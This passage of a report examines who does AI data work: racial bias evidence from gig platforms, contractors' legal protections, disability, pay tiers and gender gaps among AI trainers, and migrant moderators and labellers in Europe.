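Fiverr's workers also live all over the world, and the analysis does not control for country, although the profiles list it. A Black designer on Fiverr may be more likely than a white one to live in Nigeria or Kenya, so clients may be reacting to the country. The TaskRabbit profiles all came from American cities, which avoids this problem, but the racial differences in their ratings were slight. The study is therefore weaker evidence of racial bias inside one rich country than its headline results suggest. An experiment that posted identical profiles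 with different photographs would provide stronger evidence. Hannák and colleagues cite a field experiment on the rental site Airbnb that varied names instead, and found that hosts were less likely to accept otherwise identical guests with distinctively Black names.

An American data worker who suspects discrimination may have a weaker legal case than an ordinary employee. About a fifth of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey were independent contractors, whom the main federal laws on workplace discrimination do not cover. Race is a partial exception, because an 1866 law forbids racial discrimination in making contracts and courts have applied it to contractors. But a worker needs evidence, and workers who are not offered a task rarely learn who received it.

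### Disability and working from home

Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey stand out more for disability than for race. About 34 per cent reported a disability, compared with roughly one in twenty workers in federal employment statistics and over a quarter of all adults in health surveys that include retired people. The share depends heavily on who answers and how researchers ask, but 34 per cent is high by either standard.

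The likely reason is that people can do the work at home and stop when they need to. One contractor who rated answers for Google caught COVID three times in a campus job, with worse after-effects each time, and returned to online work to avoid another infection. Worker networks may also have spread the survey among people with similar needs. Among Outlier annotators who valued flexibility, 13 per cent said it gave them time to look after their health.

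Employers seem to do little to adapt the work to people's disabilities. Only three of the 42 people who answered the question had an accommodation for one. Timed tasks could be a particular problem, because more than half of the workers with time targets said these were often too short for accurate work, and a person with chronic pain or poor eyesight might need longer still. Being able to work from home may give such workers a strong reason to stay in a job that treats them badly.

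### Who gets into the expert tier?

Firms in the expert tier select people by their credentials. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), Tara Milutis describes programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists earning as much as $150 an hour, and sometimes more. Some had lost other jobs, and others were recent graduates who could not find a job. Credentials do not always lead to better assignments. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their firm had sought biology experts and then given them mostly the same tasks as everybody else.

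Rates of that kind are rare. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) reports figures from Deel, a company that handles hiring and payroll across borders. More than 70,000 people worldwide were working as AI trainers at the end of 2025, 58 per cent of them in the United States. About 30 per cent earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19 per cent earned $50 to $75, and 6 per cent earned $100 or more.

The figures also show that the median man in the United States earned $50 an hour and the median woman $30. Cunningham attributes the gap to specialism, since women held 55 per cent of the jobs for psychologists but only 26 per cent of those for mathematicians. But Deel's *2025 in Review* reports that women earned less than men even in psychology, so specialism cannot explain the whole gap.

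Women are better represented among annotators than among the engineers who use their data. According to LinkedIn figures in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), about half of American data annotators are women, and the median pay for the job is $51,000 a year. Men took 82 per cent of new jobs as a "member of technical staff", a research and engineering role at AI laboratories with a median advertised salary of $223,000.

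Neither Deel nor LinkedIn breaks these figures down by race. The Outlier survey is the closest substitute, because 41 per cent of its respondents had a master's or doctoral degree. It shows that Black graduates get onto the platform, but Oxford Economics does not publish earnings or specialism by race, so Black annotators could be as common on the $100 projects as on the $20 ones, or almost absent from them.

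There is reason to expect fewer Black workers in the best-paid categories, because of the professions from which firms recruit. The American Bar Association's surveys put the Black share of lawyers at about 5 per cent, well below the 13 per cent on Outlier. A firm that hired lawyers without regard to race would therefore still have a mostly white group in one of its best-paid categories. Nobody has tested this prediction. Large American employers have long had to report the race and sex of their employees to the federal government, but the rule does not cover independent contractors, such as those who work for Outlier.

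### Migrants in Europe

European researchers seldom record race, so the closest evidence is about migrants. According to the focus groups in Germany and Portugal, content moderators were typically migrants, and Miceli met Syrian refugees labelling satellite images in Bulgaria. Neither source shows what share of Europe's data workers are migrants. People who aren't migrants do the work too, such as John, from Brighton in England, who AlgorithmWatch reports came across Outlier in December 2024 when he wanted extra money before starting a PhD in literature.

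Language explains part of the pattern among moderators. An office in Berlin that handles posts in Arabic or Turkish needs people who read those languages well, and many of them will be migrants even if the manager hires fairly. Image labelling, such as drawing boxes around cars, requires no particular language. If migrants were also the majority of image labellers in the same cities, language could not be the reason, and their weaker position in the job market would be a better explanation. No published study seems to compare moderators and image labellers in this way.

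Migrants also differ in how easily they can quit. A Polish moderator in Berlin can resign and stay in Germany, because EU citizens may live and work in any member state. A Nigerian colleague may need a new employer to keep a residence permit. The EU's race equality directive of 2000 forbids discrimination at work on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, but it expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. Permit rules can therefore lawfully restrict people from Africa, Asia and Latin America the most. This makes the work racialised in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense only if managers also appeal to these workers' supposed traits.

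A recent change in EU law could help separate the effect of permits from that of race. A 2024 directive gives most non-EU workers who hold a combined work and residence permit the right to change employer, and at least three months to look for another job if they lose theirs. Member states had until May 2026 to apply it. If permits are what keep migrants in moderation jobs, more of them should now leave, and the gap between them and colleagues with EU passports should narrow.
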